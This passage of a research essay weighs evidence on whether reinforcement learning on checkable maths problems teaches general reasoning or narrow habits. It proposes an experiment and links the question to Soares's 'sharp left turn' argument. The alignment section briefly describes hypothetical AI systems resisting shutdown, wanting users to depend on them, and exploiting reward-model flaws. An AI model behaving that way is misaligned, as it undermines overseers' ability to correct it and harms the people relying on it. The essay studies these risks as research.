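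The reason may be that models trained with short caps learned to answer with little working. In the training records for caps of 128 and 256 tokens, the average reward stayed near zero for a long stretch, then began to climb just as the responses suddenly became shorter. With a cap of 4,096 tokens, responses grew throughout training.

Sample answers to one problem show the difference. The equation 5*x*³ + 13*x*² + 4*x* − 4 = 0 has roots −2, −1 and 2/5, and the question asks about the smallest, so the answer is 2. The model trained at 128 tokens writes only a boxed 2. The one trained at 256 gives the roots as −4, −2 and 1/2, calls −2 the smallest, and also answers 2. The one trained at 4,096 tries possible roots, finds −2, divides it out and solves what is left. It wrongly rejects −1 at first but finds it later, and its method is sound. All three answers earn full marks. Small whole numbers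 are also fairly easy to guess, especially in ten attempts.

The 4,096-token test fixes the token budget but not the response length. A model that has learned to answer polynomial questions almost immediately may do the same with arithmetic, where writing out the steps would help. In that case, the short-answer habit has carried over, and the model's skill at arithmetic may have changed very little. Making the model continue, or comparing the lengths of its arithmetic answers, would help distinguish the effect of this habit from a change in skill. The low-cap models also spent part of their 224 training steps with almost no reward, so they had less useful practice.

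### How repeated steps could rule out a shortcut

Xue and colleagues explain the result in terms of shortcuts, which are rules that fit the training problems but fail elsewhere. They argue that more reasoning steps can remove shortcuts from the set of rules a model can learn, and illustrate this with a puzzle about a cycle.

A small version has three rooms, numbered 0, 1 and 2. The correct rule sends a visitor from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2, and from 2 back to 0. The training data include only the moves from 0 and 1. If the model answers in one step and can learn every possible rule, it can get both training moves right and still send a visitor from room 2 to any room.

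Now suppose that the model must produce each answer by applying one simpler rule four times. There are three possible answers for room 2:

- **Room 0, the correct answer.** A rule that moves the visitor one room around the cycle gives this result. Three moves bring the visitor back to the start, and the fourth makes the required step.
- **Room 1.** The four applications would have to swap rooms 1 and 2. But a rule that swaps two rooms undoes itself every second time, so after four applications everyone is back where they started.
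- **Room 2.** Visitors who reach room 2 would then stay there. With only three rooms, four applications are enough to bring a visitor from room 0 all the way to room 2, but the training data say that this visitor ends in room 1.

Only the correct answer is possible, although the training data never include it. This result depends on the number of repetitions. With three repetitions, no rule can produce the correct moves, because three steps around the cycle lead back to the start. With five, the swap is possible again. Xue and colleagues prove that most large numbers of repetitions work if the cycle has a suitable length. With 2,311 rooms, at least three quarters of all repetition counts from 2,310 upwards leave only the correct rule possible.

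The chain-of-thought theorems described earlier concern problems that a model can solve only with more steps. Here the model could already represent the correct rule in one step, and the extra steps help by ruling out incorrect rules.

Shortcuts may also persist despite repetition. Here, Xue and colleagues assume that training penalises memorised answers more than a proper method. In one of their examples, the correct rule doubles a number, but each step can multiply it by at most 1.1, so the proper method needs eight steps (1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95 and 1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14). With fewer steps, the model can still fit the training data by memorising a correction for each input. Its squared error on familiar inputs is below 0.006 regardless of the number of steps, but on unfamiliar inputs it is at least 0.81 with one step and at most 0.056 with eight or more.

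They also tested the idea on looped transformers, small networks that apply the same block of layers repeatedly before answering. The task was to start at the last symbol in a sequence, find its most recent earlier occurrence, move to the symbol just after that, and repeat this four times. The networks trained on sequences in which the positions visited added up to an even number. Accuracy on new sequences of that kind was near 100% with two loops, while accuracy on sequences with an odd total kept improving up to about 44 loops.

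This test is cleaner than the one with the language model, because the number of loops is exact and the network writes no text. It is also further from ordinary reasoning, where a model can stop at any point and doesn't apply one fixed rule. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that some shortcuts may persist despite both repetition and the penalty, and that a larger training budget might then not help on unfamiliar problems.

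### From mathematics to science and programming

Zavidnyi and colleagues trained models on mathematics with tight caps, then tested them on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond and the programming problems of LiveCodeBench. The models wrote much shorter answers on both.

The table shows the trained model's score minus the starting model's, in percentage points, at the largest budget for each test. That budget was 64,000 tokens for Qwen and 16,000 for Gemma. For Nemotron, it was 16,000 on AIME and 64,000 on the other two tests.

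| Model and training cap | AIME | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 4,000 | −30.2 | −9.1 | −9.0 |
| Qwen, 8,000 | −24.6 | −2.2 | −1.0 |
| Gemma, 1,000 | −24.8 | −1.0 | −8.2 |
| Gemma, 2,000 | −20.6 | −1.3 | −5.1 |
| Nemotron, 1,000 | −25.4 | +1.0 | −9.0 |
| Nemotron, 2,000 | −13.1 | +4.0 | −4.2 |

The habit of giving short answers clearly transferred, but it hurt performance much less than on AIME. Zavidnyi and colleagues suggest that science and programming questions often need less reasoning, so the starting models were wasting some of their tokens. The science results fit this explanation, since the starting Qwen model gained less than 4 points on GPQA between budgets of about 16,000 and 64,000 tokens when they forced answers from unfinished responses.

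It fits programming less well. Over the same range, the starting Qwen model's score on LiveCodeBench with forced answers rose from 36.4% to 54.3%, so the extra tokens helped. The table doesn't show this because it counts unfinished responses as wrong, and the starting model ran out of room on 45% of its responses even with 64,000 tokens. Compared with the forced score, the Qwen model trained at 8,000 tokens is about 11 points behind instead of 1, and the model trained at 4,000 is about 19 points behind instead of 9. Forcing answers from the trained models would change their scores little, since they finished nearly all their responses.

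At small token budgets, mathematics training seemed to help Qwen with programming. With a cap of 4,000 tokens in both training and testing, its score rose from 2.7% to 31.0%. Forcing the starting model to answer, with another 1,024 tokens to write each program, raised its score to 19.8%, which leaves a gain of about 11 points. Training may have made the model better at solving programming problems, or it may only have led the model to start writing the program sooner.

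The other models show less sign of this. With 2,000 tokens, Gemma scored 33.1% on LiveCodeBench after training, and its starting model scored 35.1% with forced answers, though the extra 1,024 tokens for forced answers are a large advantage at that budget. Nemotron's GPQA score at 2,000 tokens rose from 14.0% to 20.2% with training, but it rose to 43.1% with forced answers and no training. The trained Nemotron ran out of tokens on 72% of those questions, so forcing its answers too would probably raise its score a lot.

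Making the Qwen model trained at 4,000 tokens continue after its first answer helped on these tests, although it had not helped on AIME. With room for 64,000 tokens, the model recovered 5.0 points on LiveCodeBench, more than half of its 9-point loss in programming, and 2.7 points on GPQA, almost a third of its loss in science. Its answers grew by only about 2,700 tokens. Some of the loss in programming therefore seems to come from stopping too soon.

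Nemotron was the only model whose science score at the largest budget rose after mathematics training. Its 4.0-point gain with the 2,000-token cap is better evidence of transferred ability than most such gains, because the starting model finished over 99% of its responses and the trained model's responses were shorter. But the gain is only 24 more correct answers out of 594, from a single training run. When the model was trained on puzzles instead, the gain was 0.7 points.

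### Length and accuracy in six subjects

Training on mathematics doesn't always shorten answers, and other subjects have their own effects on length. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared six subjects using Guru, a collection of about 92,000 checkable problems. In one subject, simulation, the model has to work out a program's output or input without running it.

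Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B were trained with GRPO and a cap of 8,000 tokens on 3,000 problems from one subject at a time, and also on a mixture of all 18,000 problems. For each subject, the table shows how reasoning length changed when a model trained on that subject and which kind of training improved accuracy in it.

| Subject | Length of its answers during training | Training that raised accuracy |
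|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Longer | This subject and others |
| Science | Longer | This subject and others |
| Programming | Shorter | This subject and others |
| Logic | Shorter | Mainly this subject |
| Tables | Shorter | Mainly this subject |
| Simulation | About the same | Mainly this subject |

In programming, logic and tables, accuracy improved as answers got shorter, so a general increase in length can't explain those gains. Length also doesn't predict which subjects benefit from training on other subjects. Programming benefits and logic mostly doesn't, although answers shrank in both. The length trend can also vary within a subject. When the models trained on the mixture, logic answers first grew and then shrank.

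The length measurements cover only the subject that the model was training on, so we can't tell whether a model trained on mathematics also wrote longer programs. We would need to know that to link length to transfer. The size of the transfer is also hard to judge from the main chart, which rescales each test's results separately, so a gain of 2 points on one test can look as large as a gain of 20 on another.

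Cheng, Hao and colleagues think that mathematics, programming and science benefit from training on other subjects because the model's original training data included a lot of all three. Even in these subjects, the benefit was greater on easy tests such as MATH500 and HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, than on AIME and LiveCodeBench.

Training that improves a model's score on one subject can also lower its score on another. Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained the 7B model on math problems of mixed difficulty, and separately on mostly hard ones. The model trained on mostly hard problems scored higher on AIME (21.7% versus 15.8%) but lower on the coding benchmark HumanEval (73.1% versus 82.3%).

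The study partly controls for the effect of format. All runs used the same system prompt, and each continued until accuracy levelled off, so that the model had time to learn to follow instructions. But the rewards for many subjects required the answer in a box, between tags or in a structured data format, so training could still teach the model where to put it. The transfer comparison doesn't match response lengths.

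One result suggests that format still matters a great deal. On Zebra Puzzles, which involve working out a grid from a list of clues, a 7B model trained on all of Guru scored 39.4%. The 7B models from SimpleRL-Zoo and Open-Reasoner-Zero, which were trained on mathematics, scored 0.6% and 1.0%. Partly correct grids earn credit, so even random entries should normally score more than 1%. The mathematics models probably failed to write their answers in a format that the grading program could read. Guru's training set includes Zebra Puzzles, so its model was trained on the answer format as well as the reasoning.

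### Which subjects help which

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the scores that the Guru chart obscures. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 problems from one of four subjects at a time and tested it on all four. The logic problems were about knights and knaves, characters who always tell the truth or always lie. The puzzles came from 36 other types of task. The table shows accuracy in percent at the first and last training steps.

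| Training subject | MATH500 | GPQA | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 41 → 66 | 11 → 20 | 21 → 30 | 2 → 6 |
| Science | 42 → 63 | 10 → 37 | 22 → 26 | 2 → 4 |
| Logic | 36 → 61 | 8 → 22 | 21 → 98 | 3 → 6 |
| Puzzles | 40 → 58 | 11 → 29 | 20 → 33 | 2 → 29 |

Every kind of training raised the MATH500 score by 18 to 26 points. Training on knights and knaves puzzles raised it by 24.2 points, almost as much as the 25.7 from training on mathematics. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had already seen a lot of mathematics, and that any reasoning training brings this knowledge out. Learning to finish and give a readable answer could produce the same pattern. Wang and colleagues raised a small Qwen model's score on this test by 29 points by rewarding format alone.

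The science results point more clearly to a format problem. Guessing on GPQA would score about 25%, but this model started at 8% to 11%, which suggests that the program could not read an answer in many of its responses. After training on mathematics or logic, the model still scored below 25%, so its gains of 9 and 13 points don't show that its scientific reasoning improved. They may be similar to the gains that Lyu found on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, which mostly disappeared with a more lenient extractor.

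The model trained only on mathematics scores 66.3% on MATH500 in this comparison and 82.8% in a later one in the same study, presumably because the test settings differ. That 16.5-point gap is nearly as large as the smallest of the four gains.

The order of training also mattered in the later comparison. A model trained on science alone scored 38.3% on GPQA. Adding mathematics training before science raised the score to 40.8%, but adding it after science lowered the score to 25.4%, about the level of guessing. The model trained on mathematics last may have become worse at science, or it may have stopped giving answers in the form the test required. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations because it doesn't match response lengths or rescore the same outputs with a second answer extractor.

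### The same mathematics training with different results

Transfer also depends on the starting model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many tests in other areas one model's score rose while the other's fell.

They explain this as a change in which strategies a model prefers. In their theory, training makes a model favour strategies that worked on similar training problems, while keeping its original preferences among those strategies. An invented example shows how the same training problems can help one model and harm another. Suppose training favours strategies A and B, a new problem needs B or C, and a model always succeeds if it picks a suitable strategy.

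| | A | B | C | D | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model's initial choices | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0% | 50% | 37.5% |
| Second model's initial choices | 10% | 30% | 10% | 50% | 40% | 75% |

After training, both models use only strategies A and B, and neither has learned a new one. The first model lost the effective strategy C, while the second mainly lost D, which was ineffective.

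Cheng, Huang and colleagues had a language model classify the strategies in 16 answers per question from Qwen before and after training. Over 240 questions, the average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the starting model's 16 answers to the same question. Some of these strategies may be new, but a strategy that the starting model uses once in 50 attempts would usually not appear in 16 answers.

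The two models may also have moved in opposite directions for a simpler reason. Qwen was a raw base model, while Gemma had already been trained to follow instructions, so Qwen had more to gain from learning to finish its answers and write them readably. The main comparison uses a common default budget of 32,768 tokens, with exceptions for some tests, but it doesn't match response lengths or isolate the effect of format.

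The gains on BoxNet, a puzzle that wasn't part of the training, are hard to explain by format. Mathematics training raised Qwen's single-attempt accuracy from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34.0% to 51.0%. Unreadable answers should have little effect over 1,024 attempts. Gemma's pass@1024 also rose, although its single-attempt accuracy fell. Longer answers could still account for some of the improvement, since the comparison matches the number of attempts, not the number of tokens.

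## What dependence on length would imply about generality

Mathematics training raised Qwen3-14B-Base's score on BoxNet, a puzzle outside its training, and longer answers may explain part of the rise. Even if they explained all of it, it would not follow that the training added only more text and no general reasoning ability, or that it added general ability because extra thinking time is useful for almost any task. The flaws in these two arguments show what a better test would need.

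The wording of the two hypotheses below is ours, as are the two arguments about length, the invented examples and the proposed experiment.

### Two hypotheses

The general-procedure hypothesis is that RLVR builds a single procedure for searching and checking, or makes an existing one more reliable. The procedure takes a situation and a test of success as inputs. It proposes a solution, checks it against the test, and uses failures to decide what to try next. Because the test is an input, the same procedure can serve any subject and any goal.

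The shared-habits hypothesis is that RLVR strengthens habits that help with several kinds of task, such as writing down intermediate results, listing cases, and substituting an answer back into an equation. Each habit helps on tasks with the right features and has no effect or does some harm on others. None of the habits takes the task's success criterion as an input.

Suppose a model learns during training to substitute each root back into its equation. If the shared-habits hypothesis is right, it now has a good way to check equations and perhaps a few similar problems. If the general-procedure hypothesis is right, it should also get better at checking a travel plan against a passenger's needs.

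Both hypotheses are about what the training changed. If the starting model already has a general procedure that it rarely uses, and RLVR makes it use that procedure more often, the gain is still general. The hypotheses are two ends of a range, since a large enough collection of habits would be hard to distinguish from a general procedure.

### Why generality matters for alignment

An AI system is aligned to the extent that it pursues what people want it to pursue. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares argued that capabilities generalise further than alignment. He expects that at some point a system's abilities will start to work far outside its training, but the good behaviour it learned in training will not carry over. He calls this a "sharp left turn". His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but once people could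 reason about the world in general, they invented contraception.

Soares explains the difference using an "attractor well". Many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, so they all pull a system towards general competence. The purpose the system uses this competence for is a "free parameter", and no comparable force pulls that purpose towards the developers' intentions. Competence can even work against earlier alignment training. A system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being shut down, so as it gets better at planning, it may override what it learned about accepting shutdown.

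The general-procedure hypothesis describes a modest version of what Soares has in mind. If it is true, developers who train a model on harmless mathematics problems also make it better at pursuing goals that nobody chose. If RLVR only strengthens shared habits, its gains transfer less well to other tasks, and broad competence would have to come from somewhere else. That would not refute Soares, whose argument is about more capable systems and doesn't depend on RLVR. He also says he doesn't expect evidence from earlier systems to give much more warning.

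*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay written at Goodfire AI, defends the same position by comparing a false belief with an unintended desire. Suppose a model wrongly learns that answers to logarithm problems usually start with a 2. When it uses such an answer in a program that simulates a bridge, the program gives bad results, and the model can trace the error and correct it. Suppose instead that training meant to teach kindness also teaches the model to want to make people depend on it. Nothing in the world contradicts that desire, so the model has no reason to remove it unless it already wants to.

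The essay also claims that a model probably has to be smart in general to do very well on checkable mathematics and programming tasks. This testable claim is close to the general-procedure hypothesis. Xue and colleagues trained a small model that earned rewards on polynomial problems with almost no working, so the claim doesn't hold for every checkable task. It could still hold for problems too hard for shortcuts.

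In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), Beren Millidge replied to Soares's side that judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about, so a system's grasp of what people value should extend further than its ability to act. He points to reward models, which score outputs during training and often work well despite being small additions to a much larger model. He also argues that checking a proof is generally easier than finding one, and that young children know what they want long before they can get it. Finally, he argues that a system unsure whether an outcome is good can assume it is bad, whereas uncertainty about how to achieve something is harder to deal with.

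The main disagreement is whether a system that can judge what people want will act on that judgment. Soares thinks general intelligence doesn't supply the motivation to do so. Millidge admits he doesn't fully understand how to instil values in systems that act partly from trained habit. He also accepts that a system trained directly against a reward model may find and exploit that model's flaws.

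His distinction between judging and achieving also complicates the general-procedure hypothesis, because searching for answers and checking them may not generalise equally well. RLVR could make a model better at recognising good answers in a new subject without making it much better at finding them.

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Steven Byrnes describes progress as a cycle of generating ideas, selecting the good ones and building on them. RLVR uses an answer key to select ideas. Philosophy and business strategy have no such key, so a thinker has to judge whether an idea makes sense, an ability Byrnes calls discernment. Writing soon after OpenAI's o1, he thought RLVR had improved performance on new science and mathematics problems. He had also heard that it made models slightly worse at poetry, but he wasn't sure. If RLVR builds a general procedure, that procedure has to check ideas without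 an answer key.

The best recent evidence for Millidge's side comes from OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement-learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction. They compared it with a model trained on only the standard data, using the same amount of computation. The first model scored higher on 44 of 53 alignment tests that were not based on the new conversations. The average difference was 9.1 points, and 30 of the improvements and 3 of the declines were significant. When the 5% consisted only of health conversations, scores still improved on 17 tests outside health.

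This shows that training for good behaviour in one subject can improve behaviour in others, but not that alignment generalises further than capabilities, because the experiment doesn't measure how far a capability gain would have generalised. Soares also expects alignment scores to improve before the sharp left turn, so these results wouldn't reassure him. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that their model kept more of its good behaviour after further training on inaccurate or unsafe medical answers. That is closer to his concern, although a model that learns bad medical advice isn't becoming much more capable.

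### If the gain disappears at a fixed length

The argument against generality has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The gain disappears when both models write the same number of tokens.
2. If training had added a general ability, the gain would remain at the same number of tokens.
3. Therefore, training added no general ability.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. A hypothetical solver whose only skill is using extra time well can test the second premise. Each problem has 100 possible answers, one of which is right, and checking an answer takes 10 tokens. Before training, the solver picks answers at random, keeps no record of which ones it has tried, and stops after 10 checks. After training, it goes through the whole list in order.

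| Tokens for both solvers | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.6% | 10% | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 63.4% | 100% | 36.6 |

At 100 tokens, the gain almost disappears, even though training taught the solver the very general skill of searching any list with any test of success. The second premise is therefore false if the fixed length is short. The new skill is easy to see in the 1,000-token row, where we assume that the untrained solver is made to continue.

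The premise is more plausible if it requires a gain at some length, short or long, when both models' outputs are equally long and the problems are hard enough to need the ability. The first premise must then be stronger too, because the gain has to disappear at every matched length. Ord's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet can't support that, because it compares the two models only at a short length.

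Even if the gain disappears at every length at which the two models are compared, we can only conclude that training mainly changed how much the model writes. That change may be general. A model that has learned to keep working on hard mathematics problems may also work longer on problems in every other subject. The starting model may also have already had a general search procedure and lacked only the tendency to use it for long enough.

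A gain that remains at long lengths isn't conclusive evidence of generality either. The starting model may do badly at those lengths because the evaluator keeps inserting "Wait" and the model then abandons correct answers. And a gain that remains at a short length may come from a shortcut.

### If the gain works through extra steps

The argument for generality starts from the same dependence on length:

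1. The gain comes from extra serial computation, because each written token lets the model build on earlier results.
2. Serial computation is useful for any kind of task.
3. Therefore, the gain is general.

Here the conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises are true. Imagine a model that writes eight times as much in every subject after training but benefits only in mathematics:

| Subject | Tokens before → after | Accuracy before → after |
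|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 500 → 4,000 | 40% → 70% |
| Programming | 500 → 4,000 | 35% → 36% |
| Contract law | 500 → 4,000 | 60% → 58% |

The model uses the extra tokens to record and test partial results in mathematics, but in contract law it uses them to restate the question and repeat its first opinion. Extra steps could help with both subjects, but training has taught the model to use them well only in mathematics. The theorems on chain of thought don't cover what training teaches, so they can't show whether a model will use the extra steps well.

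Real models show some of this unevenness. Zavidnyi and colleagues cite earlier studies in which reasoning mainly helped with mathematical and symbolic tasks and helped less or even hurt performance elsewhere. One study's title states that chain of thought can reduce performance on tasks where thinking makes humans worse.

A model that improves only in mathematics could still have learned a general procedure, such as searching. Searching can't help much if a question depends on a fact the model doesn't know, or if the answer is obvious after a few steps. A fair test in another subject therefore has to use problems on which longer reasoning is known to help. The starting model's scores with forced answers showed that the programming problems in LiveCodeBench meet this condition for Qwen3.5-4B.

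The patterns that a study might find therefore support fairly limited conclusions:

| Pattern | What we can conclude | What we still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| The gain appears only with long answers | Longer answers are part of how the gain works | Whether the model uses length as well in other subjects |
| The gain disappears at every common length | Training mainly changed how much the model writes | Whether the starting model already had a general procedure |
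| Answers get longer everywhere, but accuracy rises only in mathematics | The tendency to write more transferred, but its benefit didn't | Whether the other tests needed long reasoning |
| The gain remains at a common length in untrained subjects | Something other than length transferred | Whether it is a general procedure or a habit that suits those subjects |

### Correct answers and other goals

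None of these patterns shows whether a procedure would work for a different goal. RLVR rewards correct answers and the usual tests count them, so a model that can only look for the correct answer gets the same score as one that can search for whatever it is asked to find.

A mathematical example from Xue and colleagues helps to separate generality across data from generality across goals. A small network sees pairs of numbers related by *y* = *βx* and has to estimate *β*. It starts from zero and refines its estimate *k* times, using the same weights each time. Its training data come in two versions, in which the inputs have different variances. Let *a* be the average of the two variances and *b* half the difference between them. For any even *k*, the network can learn to estimate *β* perfectly on both versions. On new data with variance *γ*, its error as a fraction of *β* has the size of

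((*a* − *γ*)^*k* − *b*^*k*) / (*a*^*k* − *b*^*k*)

Suppose the training variances are 1 and 3, so *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, and the new data have a variance of 2. The estimate is off by 1/3 with two steps, 1/15 with four, and 1/255 with eight. The score on the training data is perfect in all three cases, so it does not reflect the improvement.

Xue and colleagues prove that, as *k* grows, the network's rule approaches gradient descent, a method that repeatedly adjusts an estimate to reduce squared error. Gradient descent works for data of any variance if the adjustments are small enough. In this sense, training with more steps leads the network to a more general procedure.

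But the procedure still has only one goal. With noisy data, someone might prefer the estimate that minimizes the largest single error, and the network has no input for specifying that goal. It could therefore pass every test on new data without being the kind of engine Soares describes, which would work for any goal.

Language models do have such an input, since users can state a goal in the prompt. It is unclear whether RLVR improves the model's search for that goal or only for the kind of answer it rewards. The nearest evidence is about answer format. In most of Chang and colleagues' runs, training with the box format made a model less likely to use hash signs when asked. This may be weak evidence about deeper goals, because a model can find what the user wanted and still write it in the wrong format.

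### An experiment to tell the hypotheses apart

A better experiment would change only the goal of the problem. For example, given the numbers 4, 7, 9, 15 and 20 and a threshold of 25, the model could look for the set with the largest total that is not above 25, which is 24 (4 + 20 or 9 + 15), or the set with the smallest total that is not below 25, which is 26 (4 + 7 + 15). Both versions have the same 31 possible sets.

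The two goals can also be made equally hard. All five numbers add up to 55, so the numbers left out of the best set for "not above 25" form the best set for "not below 30". If the test includes both limits in each pair, every problem with one goal has an equivalent with the other.

Researchers would train a model with RLVR on thousands of "not above" problems and no "not below" problems. They would then test the starting model and the trained model on both goals.

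The experiment also needs a subject that the training didn't cover, and putting the same numbers in a new story wouldn't be enough. One option is a set of witness statements. The familiar goal would be to find the largest group of statements that can all be true, and the changed goal would be to find the smallest group that can't all be true. One goal may be harder than the other, so the researchers should choose problems on which the starting model does about equally well at both.

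The training cap should be well above the starting model's usual response length, so that training doesn't teach the model to stop early. Zavidnyi and colleagues suggest training with several budgets and keeping long successful responses in the training data, but leave both to future work.

At test time, both models would answer at several matched lengths, for example 500, 2,000 and 8,000 tokens. The evaluators would force either model to answer when it reached the limit and report how many tokens each had written. If the starting model stopped early, they could make it continue. They could also compare the naturally long answers that each model gives to the same questions. The same extractor would be used to find all the answers, wherever they appear, and people who don't know which model wrote them would check a sample.

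The hypotheses make these predictions about the gain from training:

| Test | General procedure | Shared habits | Existing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained subject and goal, short answers | Any gain may be small | Any gain may be small | Partly filled by Zavidnyi and colleagues, who forced answers only from the starting model |
| Trained subject and goal, long answers | Gain | Gain | Partly filled by Zavidnyi and colleagues, but only after training with tight caps |
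| Untrained subject where the same habits help | Gain | Gain | Partly filled by Xue and colleagues, who matched the budget but not the length |
| Untrained subject that needs other habits | Gain, if the model knows the subject | Little or no gain | Partly filled by Cheng, Hao and colleagues, who did not match lengths |
| Trained subject, changed goal | Gain of similar size | Much smaller gain, or a loss | None in the studies discussed |
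| Untrained subject, changed goal | Gain | Little or no gain | None in the studies discussed |

Only the last three rows separate the hypotheses, and existing studies cover just one of those rows, incompletely. Zavidnyi and colleagues' results for long answers test neither hypothesis well. Their models learned to write less under tight caps, so the losses at large budgets could occur whether the training strengthened a general procedure or a set of habits.

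The evidence from Cheng, Hao and colleagues tends to support shared habits, because logic, simulation and tables benefited mainly from training on the same subject. They also compared pass@k before and after training on the full Guru collection. On AIME, the 7B starting model caught up with its trained version at 64 samples, but on Zebra Puzzles the trained models did better than their starting models even with many samples. The researchers infer that RLVR is more likely to teach new skills in subjects the model has seen little of.

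If new skills depend on training in the same subject, that counts against a general procedure. But Guru's training also taught the answer format for Zebra Puzzles, which could explain some of the advantage on those puzzles. The AIME result also doesn't hold at every model size, since the 32B trained model stayed ahead at every number of samples.

The proposed experiment would need many problems because it measures a difference between two gains. With accuracies near 50% and four independent scores, the 95% interval for that difference would be about ±9 points with 500 problems per goal and about ±4 with 2,000. A program can generate as many number puzzles as needed. Giving both models the same problems should narrow the interval further.

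A small gain on the changed goal could mean that the trained model is worse at searching for the new goal, or that it overlooks the word "below" and solves for the old goal very well. Evaluators could detect the second case by counting answers that would be correct for the old goal. They could also show the model a proposed set and ask whether it meets the new goal. If training improved these judgments but not the model's own solutions, that would support Millidge's view that judging generalises further than achieving, at least for number puzzles, but it would be much weaker evidence about human values.

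A large gain on the changed goal would show that RLVR makes a model better at finding ways to reach a goal the user states, but not that the model would adopt a goal of its own or that its good behaviour would fail as its abilities grew. To test the claim that capabilities generalise further than alignment, researchers would have to run alignment tests on the same models and measure both kinds of transfer on a common scale.

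One possible measure of generality is the share of a gain that carries over to new tests. In the main experiment by Jagadeesh and colleagues, the score on the trained kind of conversation rose by about 20 points and the average on the other tests rose by about 9, a share of 45%. The same calculation for RLVR would be comparable only if a point meant roughly the same thing on every test, but alignment scores and puzzle accuracy don't have a common unit.
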